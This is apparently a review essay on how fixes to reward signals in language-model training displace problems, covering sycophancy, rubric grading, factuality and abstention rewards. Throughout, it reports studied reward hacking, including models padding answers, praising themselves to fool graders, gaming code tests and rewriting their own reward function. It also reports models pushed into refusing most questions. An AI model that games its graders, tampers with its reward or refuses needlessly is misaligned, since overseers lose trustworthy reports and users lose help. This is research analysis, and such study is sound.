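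The tendency to accept the user's framing was hard to fix. When the researchers told GPT-4o to challenge the user's assumptions, its score improved, but its challenges were superficial and less useful than those people had written. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) also tried DPO in *ELEPHANT*, the published version of this work, but the behaviour was hard to reduce that way too.

Preference data offers a possible explanation. Among 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public datasets, the preferred answers contained more validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. Ordinary preference training therefore rewards comforting and hedging, but does not clearly reward either questioning a premise or leaving it alone. Models may accept premises mainly because they learn to answer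 questions as asked. Training that discourages warm phrases would not change this.

One model can validate users less than another and still accept their framing more often. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports results for two openly released models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, after DPO, on posts where Reddit users had blamed the writer. OLMo validated the writer in 88% of its replies and accepted the framing in 71%, while Tülu validated the writer in 51% and accepted the framing in 91%. Someone who chose the model that validates less would therefore get the one that questions fewer premises. However, the models were trained separately and neither is a repaired version of the other, so the difference is not evidence that suppressing one behaviour strengthens the other.

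Framing sycophancy may also be hard to reduce partly because of how it is measured. In *FIGS* (2026), a language model answered 50 prompts in six styles, five of them correct and one deliberately sycophantic. ELEPHANT's framing label applied to 70% to 96% of the replies in every style. It applied to 96% of the sycophantic replies, and also to 96% of the correct replies that worked within the user's stated goal. No cut-off could accept all the correct styles and reject the sycophantic one. A model should usually accept a user's goals, since they are often reasonable, so a training method that drove this score to zero would produce an assistant that is tiresome because it challenges them too often.

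The validation score also has faults. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that language-model judges sometimes counted sympathy for another person in the story as validation of the user. A model could therefore get a worse sycophancy score for defending someone the user had wronged. Developers would need to read a sample of the answers the score penalises before training against it.

### When one fix reduces two habits

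Suppressing sycophancy can also reduce other artifacts. Whether it does depends largely on which habits appear together in the policy's answers. Suppose developers subtract a small charge c for each unit of one feature, φ₁. From the formula for the optimal policy, the average amount of another feature, φ₂, changes by approximately:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi_2] \approx -\frac{c}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_1, \varphi_2)$$

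The covariance is positive if, among the policy's answers to a prompt, those with more of one feature tend to have more of the other. A penalty on either feature then reduces both. If the covariance is negative, a penalty on one increases the other. In the invented example at the start, long answers were never blunt, so the covariance was negative. The approximation predicts that removing the length bonus raises the share of blunt answers by 20 percentage points, and the exact calculation gives 22.

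In the Reddit replies collected by Lamparth and colleagues, those that sided with the poster were shorter. Length and endorsement therefore appear to have a negative covariance, so a penalty on endorsement could also make replies longer. Other settings may have the opposite pattern. For example, if a policy pads its answers with compliments, a penalty on either length or compliments would reduce both.

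Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found a case in which the two habits moved together. They trained one language model, the Hacker, to find answers that a fixed reward model overrated. They also trained a small network, the Auditor, to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker earned more for answers that escaped detection, and the Auditor kept learning from the ones it had missed. Afterwards, the researchers froze the Auditor and used it to train an ordinary policy with this reward:

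$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer earned its score honestly, and γ sets how much reward doubtful answers lose. If r is 10, A is 0.2 and γ is 2, the policy receives a reward of 0.4. If A is 0.9 instead, it receives 8.1.

The researchers measured sycophancy by whether the policy abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed. A Hacker trained to exploit length also became more sycophantic, and one trained on sycophancy also wrote longer answers. The defence carried over as well:

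| Policy training | Sycophancy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens |
| Auditor trained on sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens |
| Auditor trained on length | 42.1% | 162 tokens |

An Auditor trained only on length exploits reduced sycophancy about nine tenths as much as a specialised one did. Training on sycophancy exploits likewise helped to reduce length. The unprotected policy is a proper control, and the effects are large and were measured on answers that the trained policies wrote.

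The reward model may overrate padding and agreement through similar internal features, which would explain the result. An Auditor that detects those features would detect both, whichever one it was trained on. In tests, an Auditor trained on either padding or agreement detected the other almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Detection across domains was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, when one of the two was code gaming, in which a model passes tests by cheating. A per-word penalty does not change these shared features, which may be why a length penalty in the GRPO experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy.

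During the attack, training the Hacker only to game code tests still raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its reward targeted agreement with users. Training on sycophancy likewise raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. An exploit that developers leave unfixed in one area might therefore make the model worse in another.

When Beigi and colleagues trained and tested the Auditor on the same habit, the policy stayed almost as helpful. With Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy fell from 67.6% to 36.4%, while the helpfulness score fell only from 79.2 to 78.6. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered sycophancy to 53.8% and reduced helpfulness by 9 points. The researchers reported no helpfulness scores for the tests across habits, and they did not measure whether the protected policies still accepted genuine corrections. A policy that kept its answers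 even when correctly challenged would still score well on their sycophancy measure, just as it would on a flip rate.

Training a model to be less sycophantic can also leave a related, more serious behavior in place. In a 2024 experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, starting with one that rewarded political flattery. The resulting models rewrote their own reward function a small share of the time in a task they had not seen before. Retraining them not to exploit the early tasks made this less common but did not eliminate it.

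*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that sycophancy increases when a user makes a statement instead of asking a question, and still more when the user states a firm conviction. A fix that works on neutral questions may therefore fail with the users who are most certain, so developers should test with both neutral questions and firm convictions, before and after training.

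### ChatGPT's changes of tone

OpenAI has corrected ChatGPT several times after complaints. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that made it conspicuously flattering. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

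The OpenAI case is an example of how changing one part of a reward can strengthen a habit that another part had been limiting. The model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch did not include one for sycophancy.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The system card, a safety report published with the model, lists sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

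Many users then objected that GPT-5 was colder and less personal than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from the menu. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. It soon made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question", and reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. GPT-5.1, released in November, was warmer by default and offered more personalities. In December OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis.

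Complaints about tone continued in 2026, but coldness was no longer the main one. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, despite protests from users who were attached to it. In March it released GPT-5.3 Instant, partly in response to complaints that the previous version sounded overbearing and made unwarranted assumptions about how users felt.

The shift from flattery to coldness and then to overbearing concern had no control group, so it does not show that reducing one problem caused the next. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in far more than its sycophancy training, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version of GPT-5 that lacked this training. The coldness could have come from the new model, from shorter answers or from some other part of its post-training.

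The complaints also came from a self-selected group of users. People who disliked the flattery in April may have been content in August, while others who had enjoyed it complained for the first time. Some users had grown used to GPT-4o and might have disliked any replacement. Others may have missed the flattery, in which case the fix had worked as intended and they disliked the result. Changing taste, different groups of users and relocation could all produce the same headlines.

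An anti-sycophancy reward could still plausibly make a model cold. *FIGS* includes replies written to do well on ELEPHANT by being cold. They scored close to the ideal on that benchmark and passed the paper's own sycophancy test, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user an appropriate amount of validation. Training on only the first two measures would not penalize this style. The same risk applies to any score that counts sympathy as flattery, and to grading rubrics with rules against praise.

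OpenAI reported that it made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic, which is evidence that developers can adjust the two separately. The evidence would be more convincing if the company had published the test. A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with the sycophancy score in its reward and one without, and have people rate the warmth of each copy's answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The ratings should include conversations in which the user was right, because coldness would be hardest to justify there.

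### Training a model to be warm

Stronger evidence about warmth comes from an experiment in the opposite direction. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), later published in *Nature*, reports that models trained to write warmer answers made more errors and were more sycophantic than the original models.

The training answers were rewrites of existing ones. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and an informal style, as if the model were speaking to a trusted friend. They also required every factual detail to stay the same, kept the rewrites close to the original length, and forbade emojis and new formatting. These restrictions rule out the possibility that the models became less accurate because they learned wrong facts from the rewrites, or because their answers had grown much longer or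 acquired bullet points.

The experiment's instructions called for validating feelings, which is one part of social sycophancy, so a rise in that behaviour would be expected. The important result is that the models also became more likely to accept false beliefs, which the instructions did not call for. Warm speakers may agree with people more often than cold ones do in the models' training text. If so, training a model to be warmer would also make it somewhat more likely to agree.

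This makes it more plausible that training against agreement also lowers warmth. But the experiment did not test that, and it trained models to imitate rewritten answers instead of using a reward penalty. A model trained with a sycophancy penalty could lose its warmth, or it could keep the warmth and change only its conclusions.

An individual answer can be warm without agreeing with the user. In *FIGS*, one of the five correct styles acknowledged the user's feelings before giving the right conclusion. A worried parent, for instance, could be told that protecting a newborn during flu season is stressful and then get the same medical advice as anyone else. A developer who wants to keep this kind of answer would have to reward it explicitly, with training examples in which the sympathetic reply also disagrees with the user.

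## Rubrics that ban flattery and favour confident answers

A developer can write a rule that answers should sympathise with the user and still disagree. In rubric-based training, a grading model checks each answer against a written list of such criteria, and the model being trained learns from the score. The method suits subjects like medicine and creative writing, where a program can't check an answer the way it can check a sum. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), rubric-based training is becoming the default way to post-train models on open-ended tasks.

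Rubrics are also easy to patch. When a policy learns an exploit, developers can add a sentence forbidding it, without collecting new preferences or retraining a reward model. But a new rule changes the reward, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a length penalty.

### From a checklist to a reward

In the simplest version, each criterion k has a weight w, and the grader returns g = 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not:

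$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For a ban, g is 1 when the answer avoids the forbidden thing.

Suppose a rubric has nine points for content, and an honest answer earns six. A second answer has the same content but adds "This response addresses every requirement", and a grader that believes this claim gives it all nine. The developers then ban such claims and award one point for complying. The honest answer now scores 7 out of 10 and the boastful one scores 9, so training still favours boasting. The ban would have to be worth more than three points for the honest answer to score higher.

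Developers can instead make the rule a veto, so an answer that breaks it loses its whole reward. The boastful answer then scores zero, but so does any good answer the grader flags by mistake, so a badly written rule does more harm as a veto.

### The rules for Kimi K2

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics to train its language model Kimi K2 on subjective tasks. A version of the model compared pairs of answers using core criteria, such as clarity and objectivity, and criteria that people wrote for particular tasks. Moonshot also gave it two "prescriptive" rules meant to eliminate reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and the other forbids any explanation of why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request.

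Moonshot warned that this grading "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive" even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It explained that the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging, including phrases such as "I might be wrong", and that the core criteria ask for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. Moonshot concluded that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty" and suggested that later versions might treat uncertainty more carefully.

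This was a prediction. Moonshot did not report how confidence changed during training, or compare Kimi K2 with a version trained without the rules. The side effect is plausible, but this account does not show whether it happened or how much it harmed the answers.

The wording is also puzzling because neither prescriptive rule mentions hedging. "I might be wrong" is neither a compliment nor an explanation of why an answer is good. Perhaps Moonshot gave the grader broader instructions, or expected it to treat the second rule as a ban on all comments that an answer makes about itself. That would be an easy mistake, since "this answer is accurate" and "this answer may not be accurate" are both comments on reliability. But only the second is useful, because it gives the reader a reason to check.

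If confidence rose because the rubric forbids hedging, the case would be closer to overcorrection than relocation. That rule removes hedges directly, so answers could sound surer even if the model weren't replacing flattery with confidence. The GRPO experiment was different because its length penalty did not mention confidence. The ban on opening compliments alone gives a model no obvious reason to become more assertive. Developers could check by training one policy with only that ban, another with both rules and a third with neither, then comparing their calibration on ambiguous questions.

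### Answers that vouch for themselves

There are good reasons to ban self-justification. He and colleagues (2025), cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, observed that models wrote long self-evaluations to fool a grader. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an idea of how much credit this tactic can earn.

The paper compares two policies trained on science questions with rubrics. One began by imitating answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy the rubrics. The other began with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's feedback on them. After 600 steps of reward training, a keyword and phrase search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers for citing the rubric or describing their own merits, compared with 1.7% of the second's.

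The researchers then told the same grader to give no credit for such claims alone, and had it regrade the flagged answers. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost about 0.57 each on average. The second policy's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but a small change was almost guaranteed because so few of its answers were flagged. We can't tell from this comparison whether the stricter instruction would also have lowered the scores of honest answers.

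Most of the first policy's unearned credit probably came from its claims about itself. But the researchers only regraded existing answers and did not retrain the policy with the new instruction, so the result doesn't show what the policy would have done once boasting no longer raised its score.

### Rubric anchors

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, did continue training after adding rules. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly released model, and built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs that focused on a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without getting better at the task. The researchers collected answers with unusually high rewards, grouped the recurring tricks and wrote a separate rubric to defend against them, which they used in all the later, more complex stages. Their system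 also lets such a rubric act as a veto.

They report that the defence rubric prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, so they could train for longer. They give no exploit rates for this improvement, and the rubric may not explain all of it, because the later stages also used different tasks and criteria. The finished model scored an average of 5.2 points higher than the original across seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, but that gain reflects the whole training programme.

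Their search for answers with abnormally high rewards would also miss some substitutes, such as a new habit that earned a modest bonus on every answer. A longer, more stable run does not prove that the model had stopped exploiting the rubric either, since exploitation can grow steadily.

One of the paper's style rubrics shows how a rule against one artifact might encourage another. It penalises anything that sounds artificial or preachy, and favours sensory details and wisdom drawn from lived experience. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a moment on a windy mountain that it claimed to remember. The question invites make-believe, and Huang and colleagues present the answer as a stylistic success. A single sample can't show that the rubric made invented memories more common, but a developer using such a rule would have reason to track how often they occur.

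### Exploiting a fixed rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, in separate runs with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other training settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

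Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria on which an answer had gained credit since the last check. They calculated what share of these credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Separately, judges who did not see the rubric rated overall quality from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| New credits rejected by the panel, medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
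| New credits rejected by the panel, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Final length relative to start, medical | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Final length relative to start, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Change in overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak grader, most of the new credit was eventually undeserved, even when counting only credit that all three judges rejected. The policy trained with that grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 on HealthBench, a separate medical test, by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion weights, showed about the same 25-point rise in rejected credits under the weak grader, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

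The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of mistaken credit by cause. In 36%, the grader had accepted part of a multi-part requirement, and in 35% it had credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it had accepted a related claim or topic in place of the exact one. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy was exploiting the same kinds of error more often instead of switching between them.

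Replacing the weak grader with the strong one is also a fix, with the weak-grader runs as its control. The strong grader gave about one seventh as many mistaken credits, in nearly the same proportions, and answers grew less and lost less quality. These measures show no sign of relocation. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the result held in both subjects.

Better grading still did not make the answers better than the starting model's. In the medical run with the strong grader, a panel of three judge models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

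| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubric's balance of criteria explains this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. The share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although its safety rating fell slightly.

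The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53. They also tended to contain more false claims, but the number of criteria met was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Longer answers may therefore have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test their explanation by training a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

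The ratings made without the rubric are also slanted. Judges had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the factual score partly a measure of length, so the falls in correctness and conciseness are not fully independent findings.

In this case, the policy exploited a fixed rubric, which is not relocation. It learned to add facts and disclaimers because the rubric had always rewarded them, and nobody had penalised an artifact. The quality ratings compare one policy before and after training, whereas the definition from Lamparth and colleagues requires comparing two policies. A test of relocation would add a new rule to the same rubric, such as one against padding, train a second policy, and check what it did more often than the first.

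### Adding rules

The medical rubrics seem to need more bans. An answer that broke every existing one could still score about 0.91 if it met all the other criteria. But simply making a rubric longer may not help. Huang and colleagues found that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. A new requirement to mention something further encourages the policy to write more. A ban can close a known exploit if it carries enough weight, but it can also forbid something useful, as a ban on hedging would. Developers can much more easily list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead.

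HealthBench's rubric gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and bans. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same medical policy HealthBench questions, its overall rating fell by 0.24 compared with the starting model, instead of 1.02. The policy never trained on this better-balanced rubric, so the smaller drop may come from the different questions.

Several papers propose ways to improve the rules or make them harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training begins. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed programs to check criteria where possible, which leaves fewer criteria on which a policy could mislead a grader. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a second rubric made only of prohibitions. A model writes them after reading the parts of an answer that earned no credit for content, and it is allowed to prohibit only faults it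 finds there. These prohibitions should be more relevant than a developer's guesses, but they might also cover honest caveats, which seldom earn credit for content.

Stopping training earlier avoids the risk of adding a bad rule to the rubric. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's score peaked at around step 250, while the training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to locate that peak without the panel. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But early stopping can't correct the rubric, and would not solve the problem of a policy that gets steadily better at satisfying incomplete criteria.

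The direct experiment would train matched policies with and without defensive rules and compare both quality and off-target features. Mahmoud and colleagues name targeted negative criteria as a next step, and the regrading in *OPD Before RL* did not involve training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the policy can't optimise for a fixed list, and its evaluation method would be useful for this comparison. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger one both grade answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers track the stronger grader's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training grader credits. They also track the full training reward, to check that a fix has not merely slowed learning. These measures can show whether a policy is exploiting its grader's errors, but a policy that became overconfident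 could pass all of them if the rubric had no criterion for calibration.

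## Rewarding factual precision and getting less informative answers

The rubric-trained medical policy made more false claims as its answers got longer, because it was rewarded mostly for mentioning things. A developer could instead reward the share of an answer's claims that are true. A model can raise that share by making fewer mistakes, but also by saying less, adding true statements that nobody asked for, or declining to answer.

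### How precision is scored

Developers score a long answer, such as a biography, by having a language model split it into separate claims. They look for evidence on each claim with a search engine or in a set of documents, and a model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. If F of the T claims are supported, the answer's precision is F/T.

An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a factual precision of 90%, while one with three out of three scores 100%, although it gives the reader 15 fewer facts. Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, which is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in the answer. It also doesn't measure whether a claim is relevant to the question.

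### Meta's factuality experiment

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case of the second problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model at Meta gave an answer that was detailed and precise but mostly useless. It identified him as an immigration attorney, with a note that the model had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

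They designed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer beats the original model's}]$$

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second rewards detail. The third adds μ if a judge prefers the new answer to one from the model before this training. That original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also the judge. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

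Training had two stages. The researchers first had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but made the answers less detailed, reducing the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. They then applied a variant of GRPO with different versions of the reward. The results below are averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the win rate against the original model.

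| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

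Surprisingly, the policy trained only for precision gave more supported facts than the original model. One likely reason is the extra 1 in the denominator. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this term favours longer answers when precision is equal. In the earlier example, the extra 1 reverses the order, since 18 out of 20 scores 0.86 and three out of three scores 0.75. The effect is strong only for short answers; at equal precision, going from 30 claims to 40 raises the score by less than 1%.

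The policy's answers became less relevant instead, and GPT-4o preferred them only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term increased precision and detail further but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The two runs differ only in the detail term, so they come close to a controlled case of harmful relocation, in which a term meant to prevent thin answers produced more irrelevant ones. But the policy had not been giving thin answers without that term.

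Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. The paper's main model uses this version, with no detail term. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it makes 23% more supported claims and about half as many unsupported ones, so the gain in precision doesn't come merely from adding safe facts. A larger detail term brought the irrelevant material back even with the relevance term.

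The largest gain in detail came on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult factual prompts, where supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. But Factory-Hard was also the only one of the six benchmarks on which GPT-4o preferred the original model more often, which is a warning sign hidden by the average.

Chen and colleagues identified the neighbouring exploits in advance and designed a reward to counter them together, which worked better than correcting for one at a time. Other projects do something similar. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factuality reward with a general quality score, a format check and a length penalty. But this approach protects only against exploits that someone has thought of. Besides precision, detail and win rate, Chen and colleagues tracked the length of the answers and the reasoning, and the kinds of reasoning the model used. They did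 not report stated confidence, refusals, flattery or formatting, so a loss of calibration like the one under the length penalty could have gone unnoticed.

A sample answer about Bellevue Hospital also shows how hard it is to measure informativeness by counting claims. The trained model's answer left out the founder and the number of emergency visits that the original model had made up. But it included the claim that the hospital offers a broad spectrum of medical specialties, which is true of most large hospitals.

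Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with a tenth of the training steps, updating only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The reward stayed flat, so the model was probably trained too little to test the original claim.

Their analysis of "filler", claims that are true but irrelevant to the prompt, is more informative. They found that the reward rises with the amount of filler, and that 36% of the policy's biographies contained some. But other methods that wrote long biographies had filler in up to 46% of theirs. A filter for irrelevant claims removed 11% of this policy's supported claims on biographies, compared with 12% for the original model. On general factual prompts, it removed 25%, compared with 20%. The reward allows filler, but there is little sign that this short training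 run taught the policy to write more of it. The filter removed too much, since human reviewers agreed with only 55% of its removals.

### Relevance, factuality and completeness

The conflict between these goals was already visible in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had people mark irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information in a model's answers. They trained a reward model for each kind of error, then used all three to train T5-large, a small language model, to answer ambiguous questions from supplied passages. They varied the weight on the relevance reward and kept the other two fixed.

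| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |

Relevance is the share of phrases that the reward models judged free of errors, factuality is the same share for sentences, and completeness is a score without fixed limits. Doubling the weight on relevance shortened answers by about a third and lowered the other two scores. Wu and colleagues explain that the relevance reward discourages the model from including background material from the passages, and this material tends to be accurate and makes an answer more complete.

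This can be a trade-off between goals, even though it looks like relocation. Readers want all three qualities, so it isn't wrong to reward any of them, and a 75-word answer cannot contain everything a 110-word answer can. A developer who prefers short, direct answers may reasonably accept the loss of completeness. Answers from the middle setting also overlapped most with reference answers written by people, although the differences were small.

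Part of the fall in factuality comes from how the score works. The researchers found that over 80% of the factual errors people had marked were in direct answers to the question, not in background material. Removing accurate background therefore raises the share of false sentences even if the model makes no new mistakes. Between the lowest and highest weights, the share of sentences judged false rose from 14% to 24%, but their number rose by only about a sixth, assuming sentences were about equally long in all three settings.

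Removing the relevance reward, which had been limiting both length and copying, produced a clearer exploit. On the development questions, answers grew from 102 to 179 words or tokens and filled up with text copied from the passages. The completeness score nearly tripled, but overlap with the reference answers fell from 44.3 to 38.5.

### A copying penalty that produced refusals

Copying is also an easy way for a model to increase precision when it is given sources, because a passage almost always supports a sentence taken from it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, rewarding it for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a penalty for copying text. The table gives results on ASQA, the source of ambiguous questions that Wu and colleagues also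 used. All figures except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With drift charge | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

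A sentence is empty if the question alone already supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match checks the answers against the correct ones.

With the reward alone, the policy produced 14-word answers, mostly copied. Adding a copying penalty nearly eliminated the copying, but the policy then refused almost two thirds of the questions. It refused far more often and matched fewer correct answers than either of the policies trained without the penalty. Those two policies serve as a control for this case of harmful relocation, which was measured on the trained policy's own answers. The changes are much larger than the rise in confidence under the length penalty.

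The size of the effect varied by model. Averaged over five question sets, refusals under the copying penalty rose from about 5% before training to 80% in Qwen3.5-9B and 28% in the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but only to 7% and 8% in two Llama models. The researchers trained each of these policies once, so some of the variation may come from chance.

Their own method gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. It also compares individual sentences instead of giving every sentence in an answer the same credit. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B refused 0.2% of questions and wrote 3.0 supported sentences of its own per answer, up from 2.2, while exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of the original model's. Copying returned when the test for it was dropped, as did empty sentences when the test for emptiness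 was dropped. However, the trained model also refuses less often when the passages don't contain the answer, and on those questions a judge preferred the original model's refusals.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Refusing is sometimes correct, so many developers reward it explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives a common scheme for short factual questions, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer when

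$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, as in *TruthRL* (2025), and 75% when λ is 3. A model that follows this rule perfectly gives fewer wrong answers but also declines some questions it would have got right. An abstention is needless when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. The abstention rate alone doesn't show how many abstentions are needless, because it doesn't measure how well the model would have answered.

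Several experiments suggest that needless abstention can rise sharply. *KARL* (2026) compared a reward that scored only right and wrong answers with a fixed three-way reward that also scored abstention. The first almost eliminated abstention but left many wrong answers. Under the second, abstention rose quickly early in training while the share of right answers fell.

GRPO can push a model toward abstaining because it compares answers within a batch. Suppose a model attempts a hard question four times, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". With λ at 1, each wrong answer scores −1 and the abstention scores 0, so only the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. Once the model abstains all four times, every score is the same and it learns nothing more from that question, even if further attempts would have found the answer. *KARL* calls this an abstention trap.

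*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of −0.5, the small model Granite-3.3-2B never abstained and got 49% right. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question. The larger Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% at the same setting, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

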